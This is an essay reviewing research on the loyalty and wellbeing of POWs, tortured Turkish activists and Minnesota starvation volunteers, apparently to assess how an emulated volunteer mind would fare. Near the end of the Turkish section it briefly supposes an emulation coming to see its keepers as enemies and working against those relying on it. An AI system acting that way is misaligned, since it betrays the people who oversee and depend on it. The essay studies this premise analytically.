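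In *March to Calumny*, Biderman attacked the story that American prisoners had collapsed en masse. According to Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, Biderman argued that military officials had released exaggerated estimates because they wanted to show that the Army needed more discipline, and that the prisoners had behaved about as well as prisoners ever have. The first point fits the spread of the figures. The second is less comforting than it sounds, since it implies that prisoners in general give their captors a fair amount. (On the other hand, nobody had picked these men for their ability to withstand captivity.)

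Of the Americans who survived the camps, about 4,400 went home and 21, or roughly half of one percent, refused. Even those 21 were probably not all convinced communists. A 2016 review by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) discusses a book about these men and two others, Edward Dickenson and Claude Batchelor, who at first refused and then changed their minds. Most of the 23, and perhaps all of them, seem to have turned on their fellow prisoners for their own benefit, and the Chinese had carefully selected and recruited them. Such men had reason to fear going home, whatever they thought of communism. The Army convicted both Dickenson and Batchelor of crimes related to collaboration, as Foreword Reviews' *We Fight for Peace* recounts. Race also played a part for Clarence Adams, one of three Black soldiers among the 21, who later said he had refused because of the racism he had known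 in America.

Yielding under coercion is different from lasting disloyalty. A CIA review of *Coercive Persuasion* noted that the Chinese procedures made it very difficult for a prisoner not to produce some sort of confession, and some evidence of conversion if his captors demanded it, but that people still disagreed about how far prisoners came to accept what they had said. Settling that question requires looking at what prisoners did once the pressure was off.

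The Korean War prisoners did very well by that test, but going home is an easy test to pass. They had families and enough to eat at home, and a man could choose to return without feeling much loyalty to the Army. Prisoners who gave in and then resisted again while still captive would be better evidence.

Prisoners who came home loyal were not necessarily well. *Long-Term Consequences of War Captivity in Military Veterans* (Jukić, Malenica et al., 2023) cites PTSD rates of up to 80 percent among former prisoners of the Korean War decades after their captivity. The men who joined such studies may have been worse off than other former prisoners, but even a much lower rate would be bad.

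### Giving in and starting again in Hanoi

After the Korean War, an advisory committee to the Defense Department agreed unanimously in its *POW report* that American prisoners needed one standard of conduct and a first-class training programme to support it. President Eisenhower issued a Code of Conduct in 1955. Under it, a prisoner was to give his name, rank, service number and date of birth, evade further questions "to the utmost of my ability", and accept no special favours.

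In Hanoi, interrogators could get past that quickly. Guards tied a prisoner's arms behind his back with ropes and forced them upward, sometimes until the shoulders came out of their sockets. Jukić and colleagues explain that conditions differed by place and date. Guards in the South kept prisoners in bamboo cages, often chained, while those in the North held them in solid buildings and tortured them more. The worst years were before August 1969. About 40 percent of the men in the North spent more than six months in solitary confinement, and some spent four years in it.

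Isolated prisoners communicated by tapping in code. They arranged the alphabet in a grid of five rows and five columns, replacing K with C, and tapped the row number and then the column number. H, in the second row and third column, was two taps, a pause and three taps. Carlyle Harris, an Air Force officer, remembered the code from survival training and taught it to other prisoners in 1965. They soon used it to share names of new arrivals, warnings about what the interrogators were after, jokes and orders. This restored their chain of command, which the Chinese had been careful to remove among prisoners in Korea.

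James Stockdale, the senior Navy officer among them, used it to issue rules, abbreviated BACK US. Prisoners were not to bow in public, make broadcasts (the "air"), admit crimes, or "kiss" their captors goodbye by thanking them on release, and they were to put unity over self. Nobody was to accept release ahead of men captured earlier, unless he was sick or injured. The rules did not order men to say nothing beyond name and rank. Almost everyone would have broken such an order within weeks, and a man who thinks he is already a traitor has little reason to hold out next time. The senior officers asked each man to resist as long as he could without permanent damage, give up as little as possible, recover, and make the interrogators start over.

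Many American prisoners in North Vietnam kept resisting even after their captors forced them to cooperate. In 1968 John McCain, an admiral's son, turned down an offer of early release. A few weeks later he signed a confession after days of beatings, then went back to refusing to cooperate. In 1966 Jeremiah Denton's captors forced him to give a televised interview, and he blinked the word "torture" in Morse code while answering. Both men would be counted as collaborators if judged only by signed statements and broadcasts.

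American prisoners in Hanoi, then, stayed loyal by resuming their resistance each time they were broken. That is good enough for many purposes, since nobody who understood the conditions put much weight on their confessions. But it isn't enough for keeping secrets, because a prisoner who resumes resisting can't take back what he has already revealed.

This picture may be flattering, because it comes largely from the officers who led the resistance and later wrote about it. There were exceptions, such as eight enlisted men known as the Peace Committee, who made antiwar statements in Hanoi. A senior officer brought charges against them in 1973, but the services dropped the charges. Many Americans at home also opposed the war by then, so it is hard to tell whether a prisoner who spoke against it had given in to pressure, spoken in exchange for better treatment or come to oppose the war himself.

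### Thirty-seven years of check-ups

Since 1973 the Defense Department has offered the former Vietnam prisoners a yearly medical and psychological examination, and most have taken part. Segovia, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *Optimism Predicts Resilience in Repatriated Prisoners of War*, used these records to see who had stayed well. Of the 662 servicemen who survived captivity, 121 had died by July 2011, and the team had recent data on 440 of those still alive. They counted a man as resilient if he had never received a psychiatric diagnosis in the 37 years since his return.

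By that definition, 252 men, or 57 percent, were resilient. A single bout of depression in 37 years was enough to disqualify a man, but one who suffered a great deal could still count as resilient if no one diagnosed him. Clinicians could not diagnose PTSD before 1980, when the psychiatric manual first included it. Of the 188 men with a diagnosis, 112 had PTSD alone and 29 had more than one disorder.

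The team narrowed 109 possible predictors to six, of which optimism was the strongest. They defined optimism as a tendency to see a setback as temporary, limited and caused by circumstances, rather than as lasting, affecting everything and one's own fault. The odds of being resilient were about five times as high for the most optimistic third of the men as for the least optimistic third.

Odds ratios like this are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Segovia and colleagues write that optimists were "5 times more likely" to be resilient, and say the same of officers compared with enlisted men. But 64 percent of officers and 23 percent of enlisted men were resilient, so officers were a little under three times as likely to be resilient, which is still a large gap.

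Time in solitary confinement ranged from none to seven and a half years, but it accounted for only 1 or 2 percent of the variation in who stayed well, while optimism accounted for 14 to 17 percent. When the team put all six predictors into one model, only optimism and age at capture still reliably predicted resilience. Each extra year of age raised the odds of resilience by about a tenth.

The full model classified 70 percent of the men correctly, but guessing "resilient" every time would have been right for 58 percent. The model identified 87 percent of the resilient men, which means it missed slightly more than half of those who became ill.

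Timing is also a problem, because nobody measured the men's optimism before their capture. The scores date from around 1975, two years after most of the men came home, so optimism may have kept them healthy, or being healthy may have made them optimistic. Segovia and colleagues found that optimism still predicted resilience after they adjusted for signs of disorder on the same personality questionnaire, which helps somewhat. But they did not have the men's individual answers, so they estimated optimism from the questionnaire's scales, many of which psychologists designed to detect mental trouble. Their optimism scores could therefore partly reflect how well the men were doing when they filled in the questionnaire.

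*Psychosocial facets of resilience*, a review of what helps people after trauma, quotes a different view from Stockdale. Asked who did not make it out of Vietnam, he said, "Oh, that's easy, the optimists," meaning the men who kept saying that they would be out by Christmas. The two claims are partly compatible, because a man can refuse to blame himself for his situation and think that it will end someday without naming a date. The study cannot show that Stockdale was wrong, because he was describing how men behaved in prison and the men answered the questionnaire afterwards.

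*Positive Adjustment Among American Repatriated Prisoners of the Vietnam War*, which covered 567 of the former prisoners, found that physical torture was linked to distress on returning home, which in turn predicted poorer adjustment about thirty years later. But in *Posttraumatic growth in former Vietnam prisoners of war* (2008), thirty former prisoners reported moderate personal growth, especially in personal strength and appreciation of life.

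### Harm that came late

The Israeli prisoners of the Yom Kippur War spent much less time in captivity, about six weeks in Egypt or about eight months in Syria. Both countries isolated and tortured them. In the early 1990s, Zahava Solomon of Tel Aviv University and several colleagues began studying them alongside veterans of the same war who had not been captured. According to *Traumatization, Loneliness, and Suicidal Ideation among Former Prisoners of War*, the researchers matched the two groups on unit, duties and the scores the army gave them when they were first drafted. It is therefore unlikely that a difference between the groups arose because the prisoners were weaker soldiers to begin with.

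Solomon and Dekel (2005), in *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Among Israeli Ex–Prisoners of War*, compared 103 former prisoners with 106 of the other veterans, using questionnaires from 1991 and 2003. In 1991, eighteen years after the war, about 4 percent of the former prisoners had enough symptoms for PTSD, the same as the other veterans. In 2003 it was 23 percent of the former prisoners, while the other veterans were still at about 4 percent. (Solomon and Dekel's breakdown of who got better and who got worse adds up to 19 cases in 2003, not 23, so one of the figures may be slightly off.)

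In 1991, rates of current PTSD did not yet suggest that captivity did more lasting harm than combat, but other measures did. The former prisoners had more symptoms on average than the other veterans, and *Posttraumatic Residues of Captivity* (2000) found that they functioned worse at home. Some had also had PTSD and recovered. *PTSD among Israeli former prisoners of war*, which reports the first round of the study, found that 23 percent of the former prisoners had had PTSD at some point, compared with 14 percent of the other veterans.

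Solomon and Dekel could not tell whether the new cases of 2003 were men falling ill for the first time or relapsing, so it is unclear how much of the harm was delayed. They suggest ageing as a cause, since retirement, illness and more time to think can all bring back memories of the war, and also the suicide bombings in Israel at the time. But the veterans who had not been captured also aged and lived through the bombings, and they did not get worse. Captivity must have left the former prisoners more vulnerable to these later stresses.

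Solomon and Dekel also emphasise that 78 percent of the former prisoners did not meet the criteria in either year. Later papers from the same project report much worse outcomes. *Predictors of PTSD trajectories following captivity* (2012) added a third round from 2008 and classified most of the former prisoners as having delayed PTSD. Zerach, Karstoft and Solomon (2017), in *Hardiness and sensation seeking as potential predictors*, found that symptoms rose in most of the men over the 17 years, from a low or medium level. Zerach, Shevlin and colleagues (2019), in *Complex posttraumatic stress disorder (CPTSD) following captivity*, sorted 183 men by their symptoms in 2008 and placed only 15 percent in the group with few symptoms.

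These results are hard to reconcile with the 78 percent. One likely reason is that different men took part. Of the 183 in 2008, 74 were new to the study, and they may have been worse off than those who had been answering questionnaires since 1991. The papers also count different things. A man can belong to a statistical group with rising or numerous symptoms without having enough of them for a diagnosis, and Zerach, Shevlin and colleagues had to assemble their measure of complex PTSD from questionnaires made for other purposes. All the analyses that cover the period after 1991 show the increase, but the share of men affected is less certain and could be anywhere from a fifth to a clear majority.

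The latest full round came in the spring of 2020, during Israel's first coronavirus lockdown and 47 years after the war. For *Echoes from the past*, Ginzburg, Mikulincer and colleagues (2021) reached 120 of the 240 soldiers whom Egypt and Syria had captured from Israel's ground forces. Another 36 had died, and 18 could not take part because of mental deterioration. The former prisoners were more afraid of the virus than the other veterans and had more symptoms of acute stress, although the virus had affected both groups' lives about equally. About a fifth thought their wartime experiences made the lockdown easier to bear, while nearly twice as many thought those experiences made it harder. *Prior trauma, PTSD long-term trajectories, and risk for PTSD*, which drew on the same project, found that men with chronic or delayed PTSD were more likely to have the disorder during the pandemic.

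After the Hamas attack of October 2023, hostages were in the news every day. For *Eyes Wide Open*, Netzer (2024) interviewed former prisoners whose old symptoms had got worse. One had never slept soundly and was now sleeping worse than ever. Another had long checked his home for guards whenever he came in, and was now on edge all the time. The head of a support group knew 15 former prisoners who had hardly left the house since the attack. But Netzer also met Micky Seiffe, who at 78 was back in uniform running the army's blood service. The Egyptians had chained him in a dungeon in 1973. These interviews can't show how common either outcome was, but they suggest that even after fifty years we can't be sure the harm is over.

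### Why the Americans and Israelis might differ

Part of the contrast between the American and Israeli prisoners comes from how researchers measured resilience. People often cite the Americans held in Vietnam as proof of human toughness and the Israelis as proof of the opposite.

| | Americans held in Vietnam | Israelis held in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at capture | About 29 | About 22 |
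| Time in captivity | Often five years or more | Six weeks to eight months |
| Who judged their health | Clinicians | The men themselves, by questionnaire |
| What counted | Any psychiatric diagnosis in 37 years | PTSD symptoms in the past month |
| Share affected | 43% | 4% in 1991, 23% in 2003 |

At least a quarter of the Americans had PTSD at some time, while 23 percent of the Israelis had it in one particular month, so the Americans did not obviously do better. They clearly did better only when compared with the Israelis in papers that reported worse outcomes. Segovia and colleagues also had no comparison group of uncaptured airmen, so their study cannot show how much of the illness came from imprisonment.

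If the Americans did fare better, other differences between the groups must have mattered more than the length of captivity, since the Americans were held many times longer than the Israelis. Duration can still do harm, since exhaustion among frontline soldiers built up over time.

Age is a better explanation. Older prisoners did better within both groups, so age probably accounts for some of the difference between the Americans and the Israelis. Rank and training are harder to separate from age. Most of the Americans were officers and aviators whom the military had screened and trained for years, and many had at least rehearsed being captured. The Israelis were young conscripts and reservists from the ground forces. Segovia and colleagues suspect that screening and training softened the effects of solitary confinement, but they did not test this. Belief in a cause may also soften the effects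 of torture. Zerach, Karstoft and Solomon found that Israelis with more "hardiness", a tendency to treat hardship as a manageable challenge, were less likely to have the worst patterns of symptoms over time, but they too measured the trait long after captivity.

The conditions of captivity also differed. The men in Hanoi suffered terribly, but they had years to build a community in prison, and their captors treated them better before releasing them. An Israeli held alone and blindfolded by the Syrians had much less chance of either. Ginzburg and colleagues report that some of the Israelis found isolation so painful that they wished for interrogation, even with torture, because another person would be there.

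Objective measures of how bad captivity was have predicted health poorly. In Solomon and Dekel's study, weight loss did not predict later PTSD, but the men's own ratings of how much they had suffered did. What an ordeal means to someone may matter more than its severity. Or the ratings may partly reflect how the men felt when they gave them, eighteen years afterwards.

How prisoners were treated after release could matter as much as what happened in prison. The Vietnam prisoners received a hero's welcome, a dinner at the White House and decades of medical attention. One of the Israelis told Netzer that nobody from the state contacted them for 25 years. Some also faced accusations over their conduct, and two small studies covered by *Neurobiological Trajectories Involving Social Isolation in PTSD* linked being accused at homecoming to shorter telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes,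 which tend to shorten with age and stress. The Korean War prisoners, who had very high rates of PTSD, also came home to suspicion and courts-martial. This suggests that a bad homecoming does harm, but these prisoners had also starved, and no study has been able to separate the effects of a bad homecoming from the effects of what came before it.

Finally, each study could include only men who were alive and willing to take part. Segovia and colleagues left out men who had died and about a hundred living men for whom they had no recent data. The Israeli study lost some participants to death, refusal and illness, and gained others. Men who are doing badly may avoid researchers or seek them out for help and recognition, so it isn't clear whether these gaps make the prisoners look better or worse than they were.

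The prisoners' record on loyalty supports the premise that suitable people mostly hold up under great hardship, if "holding up" includes giving in under torture and then recovering. Their wellbeing afterward weakens the premise, because more than four in ten of even the carefully selected Vietnam prisoners eventually received a psychiatric diagnosis, and the Israelis' troubles grew long after those troubles had seemed to end.

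## Tortured political activists in Turkey

The Americans held in Hanoi had age, rank, training and a cause in their favour, so we can't tell from their record which of these protected them. Turkey is a better test of whether preparation and belief protect people, because its police tortured both committed activists and people with no interest in politics.

The army seized power in September 1980. Over the next three years, the police opened investigations into almost 1.7 million people, according to *Rorschach Profiles of Torture Survivors and the Effects of Political Activism* (Alözkan, 2013). The psychiatrist Doğan Şahin cites an estimate that about a million people were tortured for political reasons in the decade after the coup. His article on mental illness after man-made trauma, *Türkiye'de İnsan Eliyle Yapılan Travmalara Bağlı Psikiyatrik Bozuklukların Boyutu*, adds that the police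 also tortured ordinary suspects almost routinely. In one prison for non-political offenders, all but 38 of the 246 inmates had been tortured.

### Torture among people with a cause

*Psychological effects of torture* (Başoğlu, Paker and colleagues, 1994) compared 55 activists in Istanbul who had survived torture with 55 who had never been tortured. The two groups were similar in age, sex, marital status, socioeconomic status, ideology, depth of political involvement, and stressful events other than torture. The groups had to be matched because activists' lives in Turkey were stressful even without torture. The participants still lived in their own country, so exile could not explain their symptoms, as it might in the many studies of refugees.

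The survivors reported an average of 291 exposures to 23 forms of torture and had spent an average of 47 months in prison. The researchers counted insults and blindfolding as forms of torture, along with beatings, electric shocks and hanging by the arms. A third of the survivors had had PTSD at some time, compared with 11 percent of the other activists. At the time of the interview, 18 percent of the survivors (about ten people) and 4 percent of the other activists (about two) had PTSD. The survivors were also more anxious and depressed, but their average scores were in the normal range.

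Torture did lasting harm to committed people, though less than the researchers had thought it might. They suggested four things had protected the survivors: knowing about torture and being ready for it, strong commitment to a cause, repeated exposure, and support from others. They could not test this by comparing the two groups, because both were committed to a cause.

### People who never expected arrest

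The team therefore found 34 torture survivors who had no history of political activity, no commitment to a cause or group, and no expectation of arrest or torture. *Psychological preparedness for trauma as a protective factor in survivors of torture* (Başoğlu et al., 1997) compared them with the 55 tortured activists. The non-activists had gone through somewhat milder torture but had more psychological problems.

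The team attributed this to "psychological preparedness", which they assessed through structured interviews. It includes commitment to a cause, expecting arrest, and knowing what torture involves. The theory is that suffering does more lasting damage when a person can neither predict nor influence it. An activist whose friends have already been detained may know which threats are usually bluffs and roughly how long an interrogation lasts. Someone arrested over a burglary has no such knowledge and may not understand why it is happening.

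Less prepared survivors found the torture more distressing and had more symptoms afterwards, but the effect was modest. Preparedness explained 9 percent of the variation in PTSD symptoms and 4 percent in general psychological problems. If we split survivors into better-prepared and worse-prepared halves, the 9 percent figure, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, would put roughly 60 percent of the better-prepared half and 40 percent of the worse-prepared half below the typical level of PTSD symptoms.

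Preparedness also combines several things that activists tend to have together, such as belief in a cause and knowledge of what to expect, so the comparison can't show how someone with only one of these would have coped.

Alözkan's thesis, which uses a related sample from Istanbul in the early 1990s, gives a sense of how large the difference in diagnoses might be. Nine of 26 tortured activists had had PTSD at some time, compared with 11 of 25 tortured non-activists. Six activists and seven non-activists still had it. That is a tiny difference, and with so few people it could easily be chance. The questionnaires showed a clearer pattern (higher scores mean more symptoms):

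| | PTSD score | Depression score | Years of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortured activists | 31 | 15 | 12.8 |
| Tortured non-activists | 39 | 20 | 7.9 |
| Untortured activists | 38 | 17 | 14.1 |
| Untortured non-activists | 32 | 14 | 11.0 |

Tortured non-activists scored worse than untortured non-activists, but tortured activists scored slightly better than untortured activists. Torture presumably did not improve anyone's health, so some of this pattern must come from who took part or from chance. The result for activists also conflicts with the 1994 study, in which tortured activists clearly had more symptoms than untortured ones.

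Education and income may also explain the activists' advantage (last column). Two thirds of the tortured non-activists had not finished high school, compared with 15 percent of the tortured activists, and the non-activists were also poorer. Education and money help people find work and treatment after prison. Alözkan adjusted the scores for age and sex, but not for education or income.

### Were the activists tougher to begin with?

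These people were not randomly assigned to political activism. Perhaps steady people are more likely to become activists in a dangerous country, in which case their temperament, rather than their cause, protected them.

The table gives some evidence against this, since the untortured activists were no calmer than the untortured non-activists and, if anything, had more symptoms. But the researchers recruited many of the untortured non-activists from their own friends and workmates, and the untortured activists were living under the threat of arrest, so the comparison is a poor guide to what activists are like by nature.

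Selection could also happen after a first arrest, if activists who cope badly give up politics and those who cope well carry on and get arrested again. The people with the most experience of torture would then include many who were always good at bearing it, and it would look as if repeated exposure had made them immune.

If the activists were steadier from the start, a project that could pick its volunteers could find similarly steady people. But giving a less steady person an inspiring purpose would not help much in that case.

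The people researchers could interview were also not a representative sample of those who were tortured. According to figures Alözkan cites, 299 people died in prison under military rule, 171 of them demonstrably from torture, and officials recorded another 43 deaths as suicides. Others fled abroad. Alözkan's sample excluded anyone with a past or present psychotic illness, so it could not have detected the most extreme kind of breakdown. The researchers found participants through human rights organisations and announcements in the press, almost all of it left-wing. Former activists who had informed on friends or come to think the cause was a mistake would be unlikely to answer.

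Luz Arce, a Chilean leftist, began to cooperate with her torturers under Pinochet and became an important member of the apparatus that had tortured her. Years later she publicly named perpetrators and victims. A study of symptoms among people who still call themselves activists would miss a case like hers.

### Other survivors and other protests

The best replication, also from Turkey, is the thesis *İşkence travmasının nesnel ve öznel şiddetinin ve travmaya hazırlıklı olma derecesinin*, which covers 101 people tortured in custody or prison for political or other reasons. About 27 percent had probable PTSD and 15 percent probable depression. The activists had experienced more kinds of torture than the others, but were less likely to have either disorder. They had also felt more prepared and more in control. Distress during the torture and low preparedness were the strongest predictors of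 PTSD, while a lack of control predicted depression. This supports the 1997 result, although survivors who are well now may remember being better prepared than they were.

Results from the Gezi Park protests of 2013 are less clear. Yeniada Kırseven and Işıklı (2020), in *Investigation of the Effects of Violence Experience During Political Demonstrations*, surveyed 514 demonstrators online. Those who had felt prepared for violence had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but combining preparedness with activism did not protect people in the way the earlier research had suggested. The paper's abstract links activism alone to fewer symptoms, while its discussion links it to more. Being tear-gassed at a demonstration is also much milder than spending years in a Turkish prison.

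Tambini Stollwerck, Sarikaya and colleagues (2024), in *The psychological impact of torture and state repression in Türkiye*, interviewed twenty people who had fled to Germany more recently. Political conviction and other people's accounts of prison had helped some of them prepare and cope, but they still showed signs of PTSD, anxiety and depression.

Political imprisonment in other countries has sometimes led to much more illness. *Long-term consequences of traumatic experiences*, a study of former political detainees in Romania, found that 54 percent had had PTSD at some time and that 31 percent still had it decades later. These figures show that being imprisoned for political reasons is little protection in itself. They don't refute the idea that preparedness protects people, because political prisoners aren't always activists who expected to be arrested. Repeated exposure doesn't reliably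 toughen people either. *When Activism Becomes Survival*, a 2026 paper on activists in the Balkans, argues that years of threats and harassment add up and can exceed what a person can cope with.

Feeling in control may matter more than belief. *Torture vs other cruel, inhuman, and degrading treatment*, a study of survivors of the wars in the former Yugoslavia, found that the lasting effects of ill-treatment seemed to depend on how distressing and uncontrollable it had felt. Knowing what to expect could reduce both the distress and the feeling of having no control, whatever a person believed. The evidence from Turkey is therefore stronger for the benefits of preparation than for those of meaning, though no study has cleanly separated the two.

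### A cause against the captors

The activists also expected the worst of the people who tortured them, an advantage that a loyal volunteer would lack. *Appraisal of self social environment and state authority as a possible mediator* reports that tortured and untortured activists in Başoğlu's research had much the same opinions of the police and the state, and that both groups were more mistrustful than people who had stayed out of politics. The researchers suggest that not believing in a "benevolent state" may have protected the survivors. A beating by the police is still horrible for someone who already thinks they are brutal servants of an unjust regime, but it doesn't overturn his view of the world.

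*Losing trust in the world*, an article on humiliation, makes a similar point about communists in Nazi Germany, who thought the Nazis might kill them but could not humiliate them. People who reject their captors' values can see punishment as a predictable part of a struggle they are losing for the moment.

Şahin is less sure that such disbelief is complete. Turks speak of the "father state", and Şahin argues that people carry an image of the state as a protective parent whatever their conscious politics, so torture by the state breaks a basic bond. Şahin also warns that isolated victims may become attached to the torturer, the only person within reach. Şahin gives no data for either claim, but Luz Arce's story is a reason to take the second seriously.

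People don't necessarily bear hardship better when it comes from an enemy. Başoğlu later studied 432 survivors from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, and Medical Xpress (2009) reports that being held captive by an enemy in war was a stronger risk factor for PTSD than torture itself. Fear of being killed probably explains much of that. The activists' beliefs seem to have helped them by leading them to expect what happened.

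People can also draw strength from a purpose they share with those in charge. *Anxiety, Depression and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder after Terrorist Attacks*, a review, found less PTSD among emergency workers who felt well prepared, had clear roles and felt that their leaders supported them. These workers were closer to a volunteer's position than the tortured activists were, but their leaders had not caused the attacks. The men who volunteered to starve for a wartime experiment in Minnesota are a closer match, because they agreed to suffer at the hands of people they trusted.

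Turkish soldiers are also a closer comparison, since their own army sent them into danger. Şahin describes a 1988 study of 220 soldiers in a conflict zone which found no psychiatric illness. Its author credited, among other things, the Turkish belief that military service is a sacred duty. Şahin doubted the result because the study relied on self-report questionnaires, and because anyone seriously ill would have been in hospital instead of in barracks. Şahin also noticed that everyone who reported such good results worked for the army, and that nobody had followed the soldiers after they went home. Both those in charge and the believers under them have an interest in reporting that the believers are well.

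### What a believing volunteer could count on

Someone who volunteers for emulation because they think the work is important would have a purpose, and could prepare for whatever their future keepers were able and willing to describe. The Turkish studies suggest that this preparation would help somewhat. They give less reason to rely on the purpose, because the volunteer would share it with the people responsible for the hardship. Beatings confirmed what the activists already thought of the state, but if the volunteer's keepers lied or were careless or cruel, that would give the volunteer reason to doubt the belief that was supposed to make the hardship bearable.

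The volunteer might then lose the belief, and Başoğlu's team did not study people who had lost theirs. A disillusioned volunteer might be about as vulnerable as the non-activists, and perhaps more so, having also been betrayed. Or the volunteer might find a new cause. Yeniada Kırseven and Işıklı cite earlier Turkish research in which people with no political commitment could become more committed after suffering violence. An emulation that came to see its keepers as the enemy might regain much of what protected the activists, which could make it calmer and more capable while it worked against the people who relied on it.

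The Turkish research moderately supports the premise that suitable people's wellbeing mostly holds up under great hardship, and it suggests that preparation is part of what makes them suitable. It provides little evidence that such people stay loyal to those who control them, because the activists were committed to a cause that opposed the people in control of them.

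## The volunteers of the Minnesota Starvation Experiment

Unlike the Turkish activists, the men who starved at the University of Minnesota in 1945 had volunteered for their ordeal. They believed in its purpose and knew when it would end. That makes them the closest human comparison to someone who agrees to live as an emulation because the work matters.

The Allies expected to find enormous numbers of starving people as they liberated Europe, and nobody knew much about how to feed them back to health. Ancel Keys, a physiologist who ran a laboratory at the University of Minnesota, studied this by starving healthy men under controlled conditions and then refeeding them.

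### Choosing thirty-six men

The volunteers were conscientious objectors, men who refused to fight and did civilian work for the government instead. *The Biology of Human Starvation* (Keys, Brozek and colleagues, 1950), the two-volume account of the results, reports that more than 100 men applied and the team took 36. Some said they wanted to contribute to science or to find out whether they could endure starvation. Others said they felt guilty about not joining the military, wanted the free education on offer, or were curious about what starving is like.

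The laboratory's first report, *Experimental Starvation in Man* by Keys, Brozek and colleagues (1945), describes how the team selected the volunteers. The team used medical and psychological examinations, interviews and references, and looked for emotional stability as well as good health. A church committee also had to vouch for each man's integrity and interest in relief work. The men were 20 to 33 years old, mostly had some college education, and scored well above average on intelligence tests.

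The men could know what they would eat and for how long, but neither they nor Keys could know what starvation would do to their minds. The report says that earlier researchers had left the effects of starvation almost unexplored, which was the reason for doing the experiment. Its statement that the men were "completely informed" of the purposes, methods, rigours and dangers before they volunteered therefore can't be quite right.

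In return, each man guaranteed that he would stay until the end, even if the draft authorities released him first. This was stricter than modern research ethics, which gives volunteers the right to withdraw at any time.

### Twenty-four weeks of hunger

For the first three months the men ate normally, about 3,150 calories a day, while the staff measured them extensively. For the next six months they averaged 1,755 calories a day, mostly from bread, potatoes, cereals, turnips and cabbage. Throughout, they were supposed to do about 15 hours of chores and 25 hours of study a week, and to walk set distances. The men then began refeeding, on diets that differed from man to man.

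The team planned each man's weight with a curve:

weight in week t = final weight + K × (24 − t)²

The constant K makes the curve start at the man's initial weight. A 70-kilogram man due to lose a quarter of his weight would lose about 13 kilograms in the first twelve weeks and only 4 in the second twelve. Every week the staff compared each man's weight with his curve and gave him more or less bread and potatoes accordingly. On average the men lost 24 percent of their weight, very close to the plan. An Army doctor who had seen the liberated concentration camps thought the men had the same gaunt faces and sallow colour as the survivors there.

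Morale stayed surprisingly high for the first few months, then sank during the last two. The men had already lost most of the weight by then, so the rate of weight loss alone doesn't explain the change. They became silent, slow and irritable. They complained most of tiredness, hunger and cold, but also reported depression and trouble concentrating, and many said they felt old. They talked about little but food and their own symptoms, and some bitterly resented how much they talked about food. They found company "too much trouble", and by the end they had almost stopped socializing.

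Personality tests showed the same pattern. On the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, the men's scores for depression, hysteria and worry about their health rose significantly, in many cases to the levels of psychiatric patients with neuroses. Their scores for paranoia and schizophrenia rose much less. So the typical man became miserable and anxious but did not lose touch with reality. Schiele and Brozek (1948) accordingly titled their paper on the men *Experimental neurosis resulting from semistarvation in man*.

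The restrictions of life as a research subject were probably not the main reason the hungry men became withdrawn. Keys's laboratory had kept other groups of volunteers for long periods, and none had become nearly as withdrawn.

### Sound minds with little will to use them

Psychologists tested the men on memory, verbal fluency, arithmetic, spatial perception and reasoning and found no appreciable decline, although the men were convinced that their intellects were failing. Keys and colleagues concluded that the men's ability was intact but that "the will to use it declined", except when a test stimulated them to make an effort. Their physical endurance did decline. Before the starvation, they could run on a steep treadmill for about four minutes before collapsing, and at the end they lasted 52 seconds.

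The psychologists compared each man's scores with his own earlier ones. People tend to improve on tests they have taken before, so practice could have hidden a small loss. A large loss would still have been hard to miss in men who had started with such high scores.

Lieberman's elite officers did much worse than the Minnesota men in far less time. The most likely reason is that the officers hardly slept, while the Minnesota men slept badly but could sleep every night.

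The men could still do well on a twenty-minute test, but toward the end they did their chores carelessly or skipped them, and the study programme "sagged badly". An employer would have noticed that little work was getting done.

### Who kept to the diet

Of the 36 men, 34 finished the six months of hunger. One man left with an unexplained urinary disorder, and the team dismissed another for psychological reasons in the second month. When refeeding began, 32 men remained. The 1945 report does not mention anyone who simply asked to go home.

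Some men broke the rules, but often in what *The Biology of Human Starvation* calls "a pitiful way". They ate scraps of garbage, raw swede, or too little food to make a difference, and then felt guilty. One man lost control while working in a grocery store, ate a pile of cookies and two bananas, became distraught and vomited. Several men dreamed that they had broken the diet and felt great remorse in the dream.

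The close match between planned and actual weights doesn't prove that the rest were honest. If a man had eaten in secret, he would have lost weight too slowly, and the staff would have cut his bread until he was back on the curve. Some men tried to lose extra weight so that they would get more bread. The staff also required the men to have a companion whenever they left the building, which gave them company and made cheating harder.

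At least three of the 36 volunteers broke down badly. One was the man dismissed in the second month. Another chewed gum compulsively, stole it when he ran out of money, and could hardly resist rooting through garbage cans. He left at the end of the hunger phase and spent several weeks gorging and vomiting. The third, Samuel Legg, tried to injure himself twice, and the second time he chopped off three of his fingers. Keys's team was sure he did it deliberately. According to Refinery29's *minnesota starvation experiment*, Legg himself couldn't say, long afterwards, whether he had done it on purpose. He stayed in the experiment even though his wellbeing was extremely poor.

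The team had screened all these men for emotional stability. One volunteer, quoted in redOrbit's *The Hunger Experiment*, recalled that "those who we thought would be strong were weak" and that others they had expected to suffer held up best.

### Why consent did not spare them

The men had excellent reasons to put up with hunger, but those reasons did not feed them. The best evidence that the lack of food itself caused the misery comes from the refeeding. Keys's team divided the 32 men into equivalent groups at four levels of calories, which works out at eight men per level. According to *The Biology of Human Starvation*, depression scores improved roughly in proportion to the extra calories. All the groups had given the same consent and served the same cause, so neither can explain the difference. (Disappointment might explain a little of it. The men ate in the same hall, and those on the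 smallest rations could presumably see what the others were getting.)

If hunger does this to a person directly, the agreement he made while well fed can't prevent it, but can settle in advance whether to go on. The Minnesota volunteers had already decided, in front of their churches and each other, and only had to keep to that decision, whereas a prisoner in Hanoi had to decide again each time the guards came for him. Max Kampelman, one of the volunteers, compared this commitment to the duty that keeps drafted men from deserting and called it "just a different battlefield", according to SciBabe's *Daily MOS*.

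Consent can also add to the suffering. A prisoner in Hanoi who gave in could blame the torture, but nobody was forcing the men in Minnesota, so a volunteer who ate a stolen cookie could blame only himself. The volunteers' guilt and remorseful dreams suggest that some judged themselves harshly.

The researchers did a lot to sustain the volunteers' commitment. They explained how the experiment was going and why each tedious measurement mattered, and psychiatrists talked to men in trouble. The study programme taught languages and foreign relief work, which many of the volunteers hoped to do after the war. Every man had consented beforehand and also received this care, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

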